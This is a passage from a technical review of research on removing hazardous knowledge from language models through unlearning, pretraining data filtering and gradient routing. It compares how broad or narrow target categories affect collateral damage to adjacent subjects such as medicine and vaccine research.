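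Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. For the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model, they steered what it learned from biology articles into a small part of the weights. Biology made up about 3.7% of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science counted as adjacent subjects, and everything else as retained knowledge.

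More of this training separated biology further from the rest on all three measures used, which were the entanglement score, MMD and another distance between clouds. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form something closer to two groups than an even scale. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

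| Unlearning method | Cost to retained knowledge, most entangled model against most separated | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent: raise the loss on biology while training on retained text | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularization: train on retained text while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error ranges | Same ordering, with overlapping error ranges |
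| RMU: push activations on biology text in random directions and hold them steady on retained text | About 4 times as high | No clear ordering |

The results for retained knowledge are all in the same direction, but the fourfold difference under RMU has little practical importance because RMU did so little damage to retained knowledge. Its losses were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of weight divergence regularization.

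The evidence is weaker for adjacent subjects, which are usually a developer's main concern. Only weighted gradient ascent showed a clear benefit for them. They were also harder to protect. There was more spillover onto them, the unlearning methods had no examples from them to preserve, and the special training had separated them from biology only about two-thirds as much as it had separated retained knowledge.

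Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. For example, steering biology into a few weights could make it easier to find as well as less entangled, and either could reduce the damage. Their experiment is still better evidence of cause than the image experiment, because differences in the data or the methods can't explain the result. It doesn't show that narrower categories are less entangled, since the target was all of biology throughout.

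### Connected facts and shared passages

A single score for a whole category hides differences between the facts inside it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) asked whether a fact with many connections to other facts is harder to unlearn. They built one network of characters, places and objects that occur together in the Harry Potter books, and another of names that occur together in Wikipedia articles on US senators. They gave each question a connection score. Each name in the question adds to the score, but adds 15% less with each link between it and the nearest central figure.

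Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters were more likely to answer well-connected questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. What happened next depended on the unlearning method:

- Training the models to give generic continuations in place of the facts weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Well-connected facts were still more likely to survive.
- Raising the loss on the facts, while holding the models' other outputs steady, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25. Well-connected facts were now less likely to survive, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

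The gradient calculation suggests why the second method had this effect. If connected facts have gradients that point in similar directions, each step to forget one also helps to forget the others. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the method repeatedly disturbs the weights these facts share. The model was also more likely to fabricate answers about the well-connected facts that the method removed.

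To test for cause, they rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected people and things, while trying to keep the meaning the same. Adding connections raised correct answers from 11% to 69% in models trained on generic continuations, but lowered them from 13% to 4% in models trained to raise the loss. Removing connections had the opposite effects. The extra names could give the model more hints, which might explain the increase but not the decrease. Because the test changes the wording of questions and not the model's knowledge, it is weaker evidence of how that knowledge is organised than they suggest. The correlations after unlearning are also small; a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

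The study measured how much knowledge of the target remained, not damage to its neighbours, so it is mainly useful for deciding what to check after removal. A developer who trained the model to give generic continuations should check the target's best-known facts most closely. If the developer instead raised the model's loss on the target, isolated facts deserve more attention.

Entanglement also depends on how the training text presents the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people and then tried to make them forget some of those facts. Their score for the tradeoff is about 0.5 when wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate, and higher when the method is more selective. Scores were generally around 0.6 or above when each fact had its own training text, but close to 0.5 in almost every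 case when the models learned from paragraphs that mixed wanted and unwanted facts.

Unlearning worked better when the target was everything in a paragraph instead of one or two facts from it. When only some of the facts were targets, it worked better if each fact had its own sentence. Facts that the models had read in several wordings were harder to remove, but having several wordings of the facts to keep made removal more selective.

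Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent and a method that subtracts the effect of extra training on the target. They added the facts after the models' main training, so the results may not carry over to knowledge learned during it. If the results do carry over, a category that follows the boundaries of documents or sections will be easier to remove than one that cuts through them. A developer who wants to keep the history of an outbreak and remove the laboratory methods should check whether the same paragraphs usually cover both.

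### Choosing between two categories

Comparing the texts themselves is the least demanding way to start. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how well this predicts damage. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately from two models with three methods. Damage was greatest for the forgotten passages, smaller for others on the same topic, and smallest, though still present, for passages on other topics. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose to 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 times its original level, respectively. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

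They then trained simple statistical models to predict the ratio

log(rise in perplexity on another set) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set),

where each rise is the new perplexity divided by the old. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the other set suffered as much as the target. The best single predictor was the distance between the centres of the two sets, which they calculated with a small separate model that turns texts into points. Sets that were further apart suffered less damage.

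The predictions are good enough for a rough ranking, but their reliability is uncertain. Su and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.93 between the predicted and actual rankings for gradient ascent on topics left out of training. In a separate check on the Llama model, the correlations for the three methods were only 0.54 to 0.59. The ten topics were also well separated, while a developer is more likely to choose between two versions of the same category.

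It would be a mistake to choose between "virology" and "methods for altering how a virus spreads" by picking the one less entangled with everything outside it. Virology includes much of the closest harmless material, such as vaccine research, so it may look less entangled even if removing it would do more harm.

A fairer comparison uses the same list of harmless subjects for both categories and counts any subject inside a category as lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that virology includes all vaccine research and has a cosine of 0.3 with general biology. If both subjects matter equally and all the gradients have length 1, each unit of forgetting causes 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 units of damage. The narrow category has a cosine of 0.6 with vaccine research and 0.1 with general biology, so it causes 0.7 units of damage. It is the better choice here, although its highest cosine is twice that of virology.

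If the narrow category's cosine with vaccine research were 0.95, the loss from removing it would rise to 1.05. That is still below 1.3, but removing the shared direction to protect vaccine research would leave less than 10% of the forgetting in each step. The category would be defined narrowly, but the model would barely separate it from vaccine research. The developer could then reasonably accept the broader loss, or leave the knowledge in place and restrict access to it.

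These estimates are best for ruling out poor candidates before a short trial of unlearning on a copy of the model. The trial should compare the categories after each has caused the same amount of forgetting on a shared test of the target. If the developer tests each category only on its own forget set, a category that misses half the target will seem to do less damage to other capabilities because it has removed less of the target.

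## Narrow and broad filters on training data

A developer who uses unlearning can try a category on a copy of the model and start again if the damage is too great. In data filtering, the category determines which documents are left out of the training data, so trying a different one means training another model from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues needed a computing contract worth $476,000 to train the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are small by current standards. Few researchers have therefore compared narrow and broad filters on the same text.

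### How a filter sorts documents

Developers have to filter a huge number of documents without using much computing, so they often run a crude test first and a more careful one only on the documents it flags. O'Brien and colleagues checked more than 400 million documents this way, adding less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They targeted the expert-level biology in the WMDP benchmark.

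The crude test was a list of keywords. A language model went through 15,231 hazard-related papers, picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then checked each term again on its own. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A term could stay on the list with up to 60% of its occurrences in general papers, and a random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "inactivated vaccine". Two terms were enough to flag a document, so the test could easily flag an article on vaccine research.

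The more careful test was a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the target. Unlike the keyword list, it can use context. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. Otherwise the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in other formats.

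The developer then sets a threshold, the probability above which a document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so a roughly 1% chance of belonging to the target was enough. At this threshold, the keyword list and classifier together removed 4.96% of the documents from the last stage of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold made the category about two and a half times as large in practice, although the written definition of the target was the same.

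The last choice is how much text each label covers. *Deep Ignorance* scored long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This would remove an entire textbook because of one chapter on the target. A filter can instead remove only the offending passage, but then every passage needs a label.

### A weak and a strict filter on Wikipedia

The cleanest comparison of a narrow and a broad category comes from Shilov and colleagues, who trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their weak filter left out only the articles labelled as biology. Their strict filter also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, another model read everything. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more time on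 the articles that remained. (The experiment also included a model trained with gradient routing.)

The researchers measured each model's loss on articles it had not seen. Raw losses are hard to interpret, because reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. To get a more meaningful number, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve for each kind of text:

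loss = α × compute^(−β),

where compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and α and β are constants. The curve gives the amount of compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as a filtered one. The table shows this as a share of the full training run, so 100% means that the filter did no harm.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
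| Adjacent: medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 93% | 33% |
| General: culture, geography, history and society | 110% | 115% |

Both filters removed most of what the model would have learned about biology. Broadening the category reduced the share that remained only from 5% to 4%, but it reduced the share that remained of adjacent subjects from 93% to 33%. Broadening also did little to slow the relearning of biology. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models further on a mixture that was half biology, the narrowly filtered model took 325 steps to reach the unfiltered model's original loss on biology, and the broadly filtered model took 350.

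The strict filter's damage to adjacent subjects is mostly over-inclusion. It removed all articles labelled as medicine, so the model learned little medicine. The weak filter's 7% loss is mostly spillover, because it kept the medicine articles but removed biology that would have helped the model learn from them. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to increase this loss, because theirs left some biology in the training data.

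General knowledge improved because the filtered models trained on it more. But the weak filter increased training on the remaining articles by only about 4%, so a 10% gain looks large. The model may also have had more room in its weights for other subjects, or the fitted curves may be off by a few points.

The result does not seem to be limited to biology. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. It may not hold for larger models, though. They learn more from each example, so the biology that the weak filter missed could affect them more. Also, the experiment measured how well the models predicted text, and a model can get worse at that without losing the ability to answer a particular question.

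### What one label per article does

Each Wikipedia article counted only under the topic that the classifier scored highest. An article on malaria might cover the parasite's life cycle, the symptoms and the treatment. If medicine scores slightly higher than biology, the weak filter keeps the whole article, including the life cycle. If biology scores slightly higher, the filter removes the whole article, including the treatment. The single label can therefore cause both leftover knowledge and over-inclusion.

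The strict filter removes the malaria article either way. The best argument for a broad category is that it catches biology the classifier has labelled as a neighbouring subject. But it also removes articles on volcanoes, plastics and hospital funding, which contain hardly any biology.

The single label affects the measurements too, because the researchers sorted the test articles by the same labels. Biology that the model learned from medicine articles affects the biology score only if it helps the model predict articles labelled as biology. The weak filter may therefore have left more biology in the model than the 5% suggests.

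Missed text can undo much of a filter's effect. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be removed. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became much better at predicting Spanish. Models can also learn from short passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an earlier model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that labels whole documents must either miss such passages or discard the English around them.

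### Removing words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests a much finer filter, which labels each token (a word or part of a word). The goal was to remove the model's capability in medicine while preserving adjacent subjects, mainly biology. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. One version of the filter left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, while the other replaced them with a blank marker.

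To compare the token filter with one that removed whole documents, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with the token filter had a lower loss on biology, which means that they lost as much medical ability but kept more of their ability in biology.

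In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced the ability to predict medical text far more than document filtering did. After document filtering, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After the token filter replaced medical tokens with blanks, the model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Models trained with either filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also slightly lowered the score on biology but not on subjects further from medicine, so even a very fine filter did some damage to a closely related subject.

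A finer filter still requires a choice of threshold. When the researchers made the token filter more aggressive, the models got worse at medicine but also somewhat worse at everything else. Larger models were less affected, because they could learn more biology from the remaining text. Randomly switching even a small share of the labels also made the filter much less effective at removing medicine.

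A developer may not have to label individual words by hand. The researchers trained some token classifiers with only one label for each sentence or document, and these worked almost as well as classifiers trained on labelled tokens. A harder problem is that the classifier identifies words about medicine, while the developer wants to remove words that make the model better at medicine. A chemistry passage might improve the model's medical ability without mentioning medicine.

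### Keywords against a classifier in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested filters on a target much closer to a real hazard, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a late stage with more scientific papers and examples of instructions.

The strong filter used only the keyword list. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage, about 35 million, and 9.36% from the late stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the late stage, which was less than a tenth of the training, it also used the classifier to check flagged documents, and it removed 4.96%. A third version used the classifier in both stages.

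The researchers measured hazard-related knowledge with two tests. The first was a multiple-choice test from which they had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second presented each option separately and counted the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Filter | Hazard-related, multiple choice | Hazard-related, options hidden | General exam (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
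|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong: keywords in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in the late stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier added in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

All three filters brought the score close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but on the multiple-choice test they removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them by how much hazard-related knowledge they removed, since a test of 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

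The narrower filters seem to have done slightly less harm. Filtering by keywords alone lowered the general exam score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real improvement, because most of the gain comes from one reading test. O'Brien and colleagues report two scores on that test for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%, so scores on it are not very stable.

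A separate test covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the results and described the effect of filtering on general capabilities, including this test, as minor. They saw no net loss in subjects outside biology. Basic biology appears in so many documents that a model can probably learn it even after a filter removes millions of them. More specialised biology appears in fewer documents, so a filter is more likely to keep a model from learning it.

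The filtered models' hazard-related scores remained below the unfiltered model's even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers. This held for both the weak and the strong filter.

These results favour the narrower filters, but they don't show how narrow a filter can be before it stops working. The filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have tested this better, because it removed only 0.94% of the main-stage documents. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with that filter but did not include it in their main experiments.

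### How many harmless documents a filter removes

A filter's recall is the share of target documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues report those figures for the keyword list, before the classifier checks any documents.

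Suppose a collection contains 1,000 target documents. The list removes 98% of them, or 980, and misses 20. These 980 are 44% of everything it removes, so it removes 980/0.44, or about 2,227 documents in total. The other 1,247 or so are harmless, which is about 1.3 harmless documents for each target document removed.

However, precision depends heavily on the collection of documents being filtered. About 36% of the test documents belonged to the target, a far higher share than in ordinary web text, which raises precision. But some of the harmless test documents were web pages that the keyword list had already flagged, which made the test harder. Without the web pages, precision rose to 58%, and the same calculation gives about 700 harmless documents instead of 1,247.

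The list's precision on the real training data was probably much lower than either figure. A precision of 44% would mean that about 3.8% of all the web documents belonged to the target, but the classifier gave only 0.94% of them a probability above 0.5. If 0.94% is roughly the true share, a collection of about 106,000 documents would contain 1,000 target documents. The keyword list would flag 8.42% of that collection, or nearly 9,000 documents, and only 980 of those would belong to the target. The filter would therefore remove about eight harmless documents for each target document.

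This is a rough estimate, since the classifier also makes mistakes, but it shows why a rare target needs a very precise filter. When almost all documents are harmless, even a small error rate on them produces many errors.

The number of harmless documents removed is also a poor measure of lost capability. Thousands of web pages explain how vaccines work, so a model can learn this from the ones that remain. A specialised method for making a vaccine might appear in only a few papers, all full of words on the list. A document count gives losing one of those papers the same weight as losing one of the thousands of web pages.

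### A good classifier can make a poor filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to identify this knowledge, from matching a list of names to giving a large model written rules. They tested the classifiers on artificial documents that a model wrote by answering either ordinary science questions or hazard-related ones from the WMDP benchmark.

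The large model with written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller classifier, trained on labelled examples, that scored 0.94. They also tried having the large model check what the small one flagged. This should have made the filter more precise, but a model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly *better* on hazard-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

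Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. This seems likely, since answers to exam questions are usually about one thing, while real documents can mix harmless and hazardous material or discuss a hazard only in passing. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the boundary of the target may be easier to teach with examples than to state in rules. Either way, a developer should judge a filter by the model trained on the filtered data and not only by how well the filter sorts test documents.

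The small classifier worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The researchers found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, other exam subjects, maths, code or prose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

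The filter was therefore narrow enough to avoid measurable harm, but two thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge remained. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a larger share, but the models and tests were too different for a direct comparison.

Outsiders know much less about how companies filter the training data of commercial models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had disclosed filtering harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the training data for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. Unless a company publishes the category it filtered, the threshold it used and the share of documents it removed, outsiders can't tell how much ordinary biology its model missed.

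### When the remaining data fills the gap

Filtering has been less reliable in biological foundation models, which learn from sequences such as DNA rather than prose. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. The model was then poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, which seemed to show that the filter had worked.

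Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that a simple statistical method could predict the effects of mutations from the filtered model's activations about as well as from those of a model trained without such a filter. The ability was weak in both cases. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, put the correlation between predictions and measurements at only about 0.2, far too low for reliable misuse. Even so, the result means that a model can fail when asked directly but still retain much of what the developer wanted to remove.

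Wei and colleagues also tested how well removing categories of different breadth holds up under later training. They trained Evo 2 further on a group of related viruses, held back part of the group, and measured how well the model predicted the held-back sequences. In two tests, they held back one species and trained the model on others from the same genus (a group of closely related species). The model soon predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data.

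Withholding a whole genus gave more protection. In one family of viruses, the model's perplexity on the withheld genus fell by about 20% but stayed higher than on harmless sequences. In another family, it did not fall significantly even after longer training. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only two examples at each level, but its direction is plausible because closely related species have similar sequences, so a model can infer much of one from the others.

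For these models, a narrow category may therefore protect harmless research but fail to remove the target. The Wikipedia experiment had nearly the opposite result, since broadening the category removed little more of the target and did much more damage. The difference probably depends on how much a model can infer about the removed data from what remains. A model can learn a lot about a virus from the DNA of its close relatives, but little about the anatomy of a particular beetle from articles on chemistry.

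Wei and colleagues measured only the abilities that the filter was meant to remove, so their results don't show how much less useful a model would be to vaccine researchers if its training data left out a whole genus. A broader filter might be worth that loss, or there might be no acceptable choice of what to remove. Anthropic acknowledges the second possibility for both filtering and removable modules, because some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

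## Giving each category its own removable part of the model

Gradient routing lets the developer postpone part of a decision that filtering requires before training. The model trains on all the text, including text on the target, and the developer can later delete the part of the model that holds most of what it learned from the target text. The developer still has to label some text as the target, and the labels can still be wrong, but some of these mistakes do less harm than they would with filtering.

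### Reserving part of the model

Ordinary training adjusts every weight after each batch of text, while gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on what the text is about. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and tried it on a 700-million-parameter language model. They chose 20 words related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and sent what the model learned from them to a small group of neurons in eight of its layers.

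Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model. Its loss rose by 1.9 on ordinary educational web pages, slightly more than on hazard-related biology papers. The researchers then repaired the model with some ordinary text and let it relearn from two of the papers. After that, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on the papers but only 0.03 above it on ordinary pages. So the method had removed some virology, but researchers could see this only after the repair.

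Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which trains the model from the start to work without the part it will lose. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training then followed a different rule for each kind of text:

| Text | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
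|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole model | Reserved part only |
| Treated as unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model |
| Labelled as harmless | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |

The first rule applied to all the articles labelled as biology. A random 10% of the other articles counted as harmless, and the remaining 90% as unlabelled. At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted whatever the model had stored there. Wybitul and colleagues used this kind of training to vary entanglement in their six models, but applied ordinary unlearning afterwards.

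### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed that much of what a model learns about a category from unlabelled text still ends up in that category's reserved part, an effect they call absorption. For example, an article on malaria filed under medicine can teach the whole model about the parasite's life cycle. But the reserved part has already learned something about parasites from labelled biology articles, so it helps the model predict the malaria article. This makes the prediction errors smaller, leaving the rest of the model less to learn. Deleting the reserved part therefore also removes knowledge that came from unlabelled text.

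Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model when they trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the Spanish part of the model, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. The leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

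They also checked which weights would change most if the model trained on unlabelled text. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved part, as absorption predicts. The rest of the model was less selective, and English text affected it only slightly more than Spanish did.

Absorption makes the method less sensitive to a category that misses part of the target. The method's advantage over filtering was greatest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text. When the labels caught all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well and did less harm to the model's English.

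However, absorption also extends beyond the target. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its activations. The model also came to associate that position with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed these words. This is useful if the developer forgot to include them, but it is spillover if the developer wanted to remove California and keep Oregon.

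### Biology on Wikipedia

Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology from the Wikipedia model than either the weak or the strict filter. On the compute scale that Shilov and colleagues used for the filters, the masked model kept 1% of its biology, compared with 5% for the weak filter and 4% for the strict one. It kept 62% of its medicine, chemistry and earth science, between the weak filter's 93% and the strict filter's 33%. It was also slightly worse at general subjects, a loss equivalent to about 5 to 6% of the training compute, while both filtered models improved.

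The removal was much harder to undo than ordinary unlearning. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to recover, while a model treated with the unlearning method RMU took 50.

The researchers also compared the models at equal loss on the adjacent subjects, using copies saved at different points in training. At every level of adjacent knowledge they compared, the masked model knew less biology than a filtered model. This is an advantage, but a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between finished models. The finished masked model had lost far more medicine, chemistry and earth science than the finished model with the weak filter, in exchange for a drop in its biology score from 5% to 1%. Longer training might recover some of that knowledge, but Shilov and colleagues did not test how much.

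The masked model and the weak filter used the same biology labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference in adjacent knowledge. Absorption probably explains part of it. A medicine article that draws on biology would have trained the reserved part as well as the rest of the model, so deleting that part would also remove some knowledge of medicine. The experiment did not isolate this effect, but masking did much less harm to general subjects, which suggests that closeness to biology was the problem. If so, the method partly makes up for a narrow category by broadening it, which also causes some of the damage that a broad category does. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and expect gradient routing only to reduce the harm for a given amount of removal.

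Strict separation also makes the model worse at biology before deletion. The Wikipedia model had been trained on all the biology articles, but it did only as well on them as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because the small reserved part could not learn the subject well without the other weights. In a looser version, which used a larger reserved part and let biology articles update some shared weights, the figure rose to 70% before deletion and was still only 12% afterwards. A developer who wants to offer the model both with and without biology would probably prefer this version.

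### A module for each category

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extends the idea to several categories at once. Each layer has a large core and one small module per category. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every such paper, but the core learns from only some of them. When the model trains on general text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology.

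The researchers report results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text:

compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss / steps in the baseline's full training run.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers falls to 3.2 after 6,000 steps and to 3.0 by the end. A model that finishes training with a loss of 3.2 on the same papers has a compute ratio of 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. A model that matches the baseline's final loss has a ratio of 1, and one with a lower loss has a higher ratio. The developer wants a high ratio for subjects to keep and a low one for subjects to remove.

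A model's ratio can be well above zero even if it has never read about virology. Much of the baseline's early progress on virology papers comes from learning English and the general style of scientific writing, which a model can also learn from other text. So a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology.

Letting the core learn from target text more often makes the model better at a subject while its module is on, but also leaves more of the subject behind when the module is removed. In a test on children's stories, letting the core learn from all of the target text instead of none increased the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04 and the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. For the larger tests on real text, the researchers let the core learn from half of the target batches.

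### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test on real text used models with 800 million parameters and four removable categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp is a fairly rare programming language and represented specialised code. Each category had about 40 million tokens of training text, or 0.25% of the total. The remaining 99% was mostly educational web pages, plus code in other languages and some general scientific papers.

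Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data. One was trained only on the general text, and each of the others was trained on the general text plus one of the four categories. By switching modules on and off in a single GRAM model, they got about the same results as with the filtered models, both for the categories they kept and for those they removed. General performance stayed close to the baseline. Training GRAM took no more compute than training one ordinary model, while training all five filtered models took five times as much.

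They also tried adding each category after the main training, using small sets of extra weights called adapters. This worked about as well as GRAM with one adapter switched on, but performance got worse in every category with all four on. The GRAM model was just as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although no more than one had ever been on at a time during training.

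The pattern held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To limit the cost, the researchers tested only one configuration at each size, which kept virology and removed the other three categories. Larger models kept their general ability and their knowledge of virology, but fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects. One possible reason is that small models improve on specialised text mainly by learning ordinary language, while large models also learn more of the subject itself. But the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects.

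These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### When half the labels are missing

In the main test, every document had an accurate label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after removing half the labels at random. The filter treated unlabelled documents as harmless, so its model read about half of the target text. GRAM switched on every module for an unlabelled batch and let the whole model learn from it. (The researchers also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.)

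With all the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A lower ratio on these subjects means better removal. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly worse than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain the better removal, but Roland and colleagues did not test for it directly.

The labels for a real category are unlikely to miss documents at random. A classifier trained on research papers might find most of the papers on a hazard but overlook nearly all the forum posts about it. The reserved part might then learn little that helps it absorb the posts. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They found that routing could work even when the labels missed whole kinds of example, although they call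 their evidence for absorption weak. Nobody has yet shown the same for hazardous knowledge.

### Twenty story topics

The most informative test of dividing a subject into many categories used about two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues first made four topics (deadlines, aliens, past eras and cultural traditions) removable from a model with only 26 million parameters. The model's average compute ratios were 0.95 for retained topics and 0.77 for removed ones, close to the 0.96 and 0.78 of separately filtered models.

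Sample stories show what the model lost. One prompt describes a boy named Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, it wrote that he looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields. The model could still write a coherent story about something strange outside, but it no longer included aliens.

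The researchers then increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 in steps of four. They kept the total amount of training the same and always gave the removable topics a combined 20% of the text. The results were:

| Measure | Compute ratio across the tests |
|---|---|
| General stories | About 0.88 throughout |
| Retained topics | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Removed topics | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Removed topics after an attempt to retrain them | 0.71 to 0.84 |

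Retained topics therefore held up well even with 20 modules. Removal weakened modestly as the number of topics grew. Roland and colleagues expected this because each topic's average share of the text fell from 5% to 1%, so each module had less text to learn from. The test can't show whether the number of modules would matter if every module had plenty of text.

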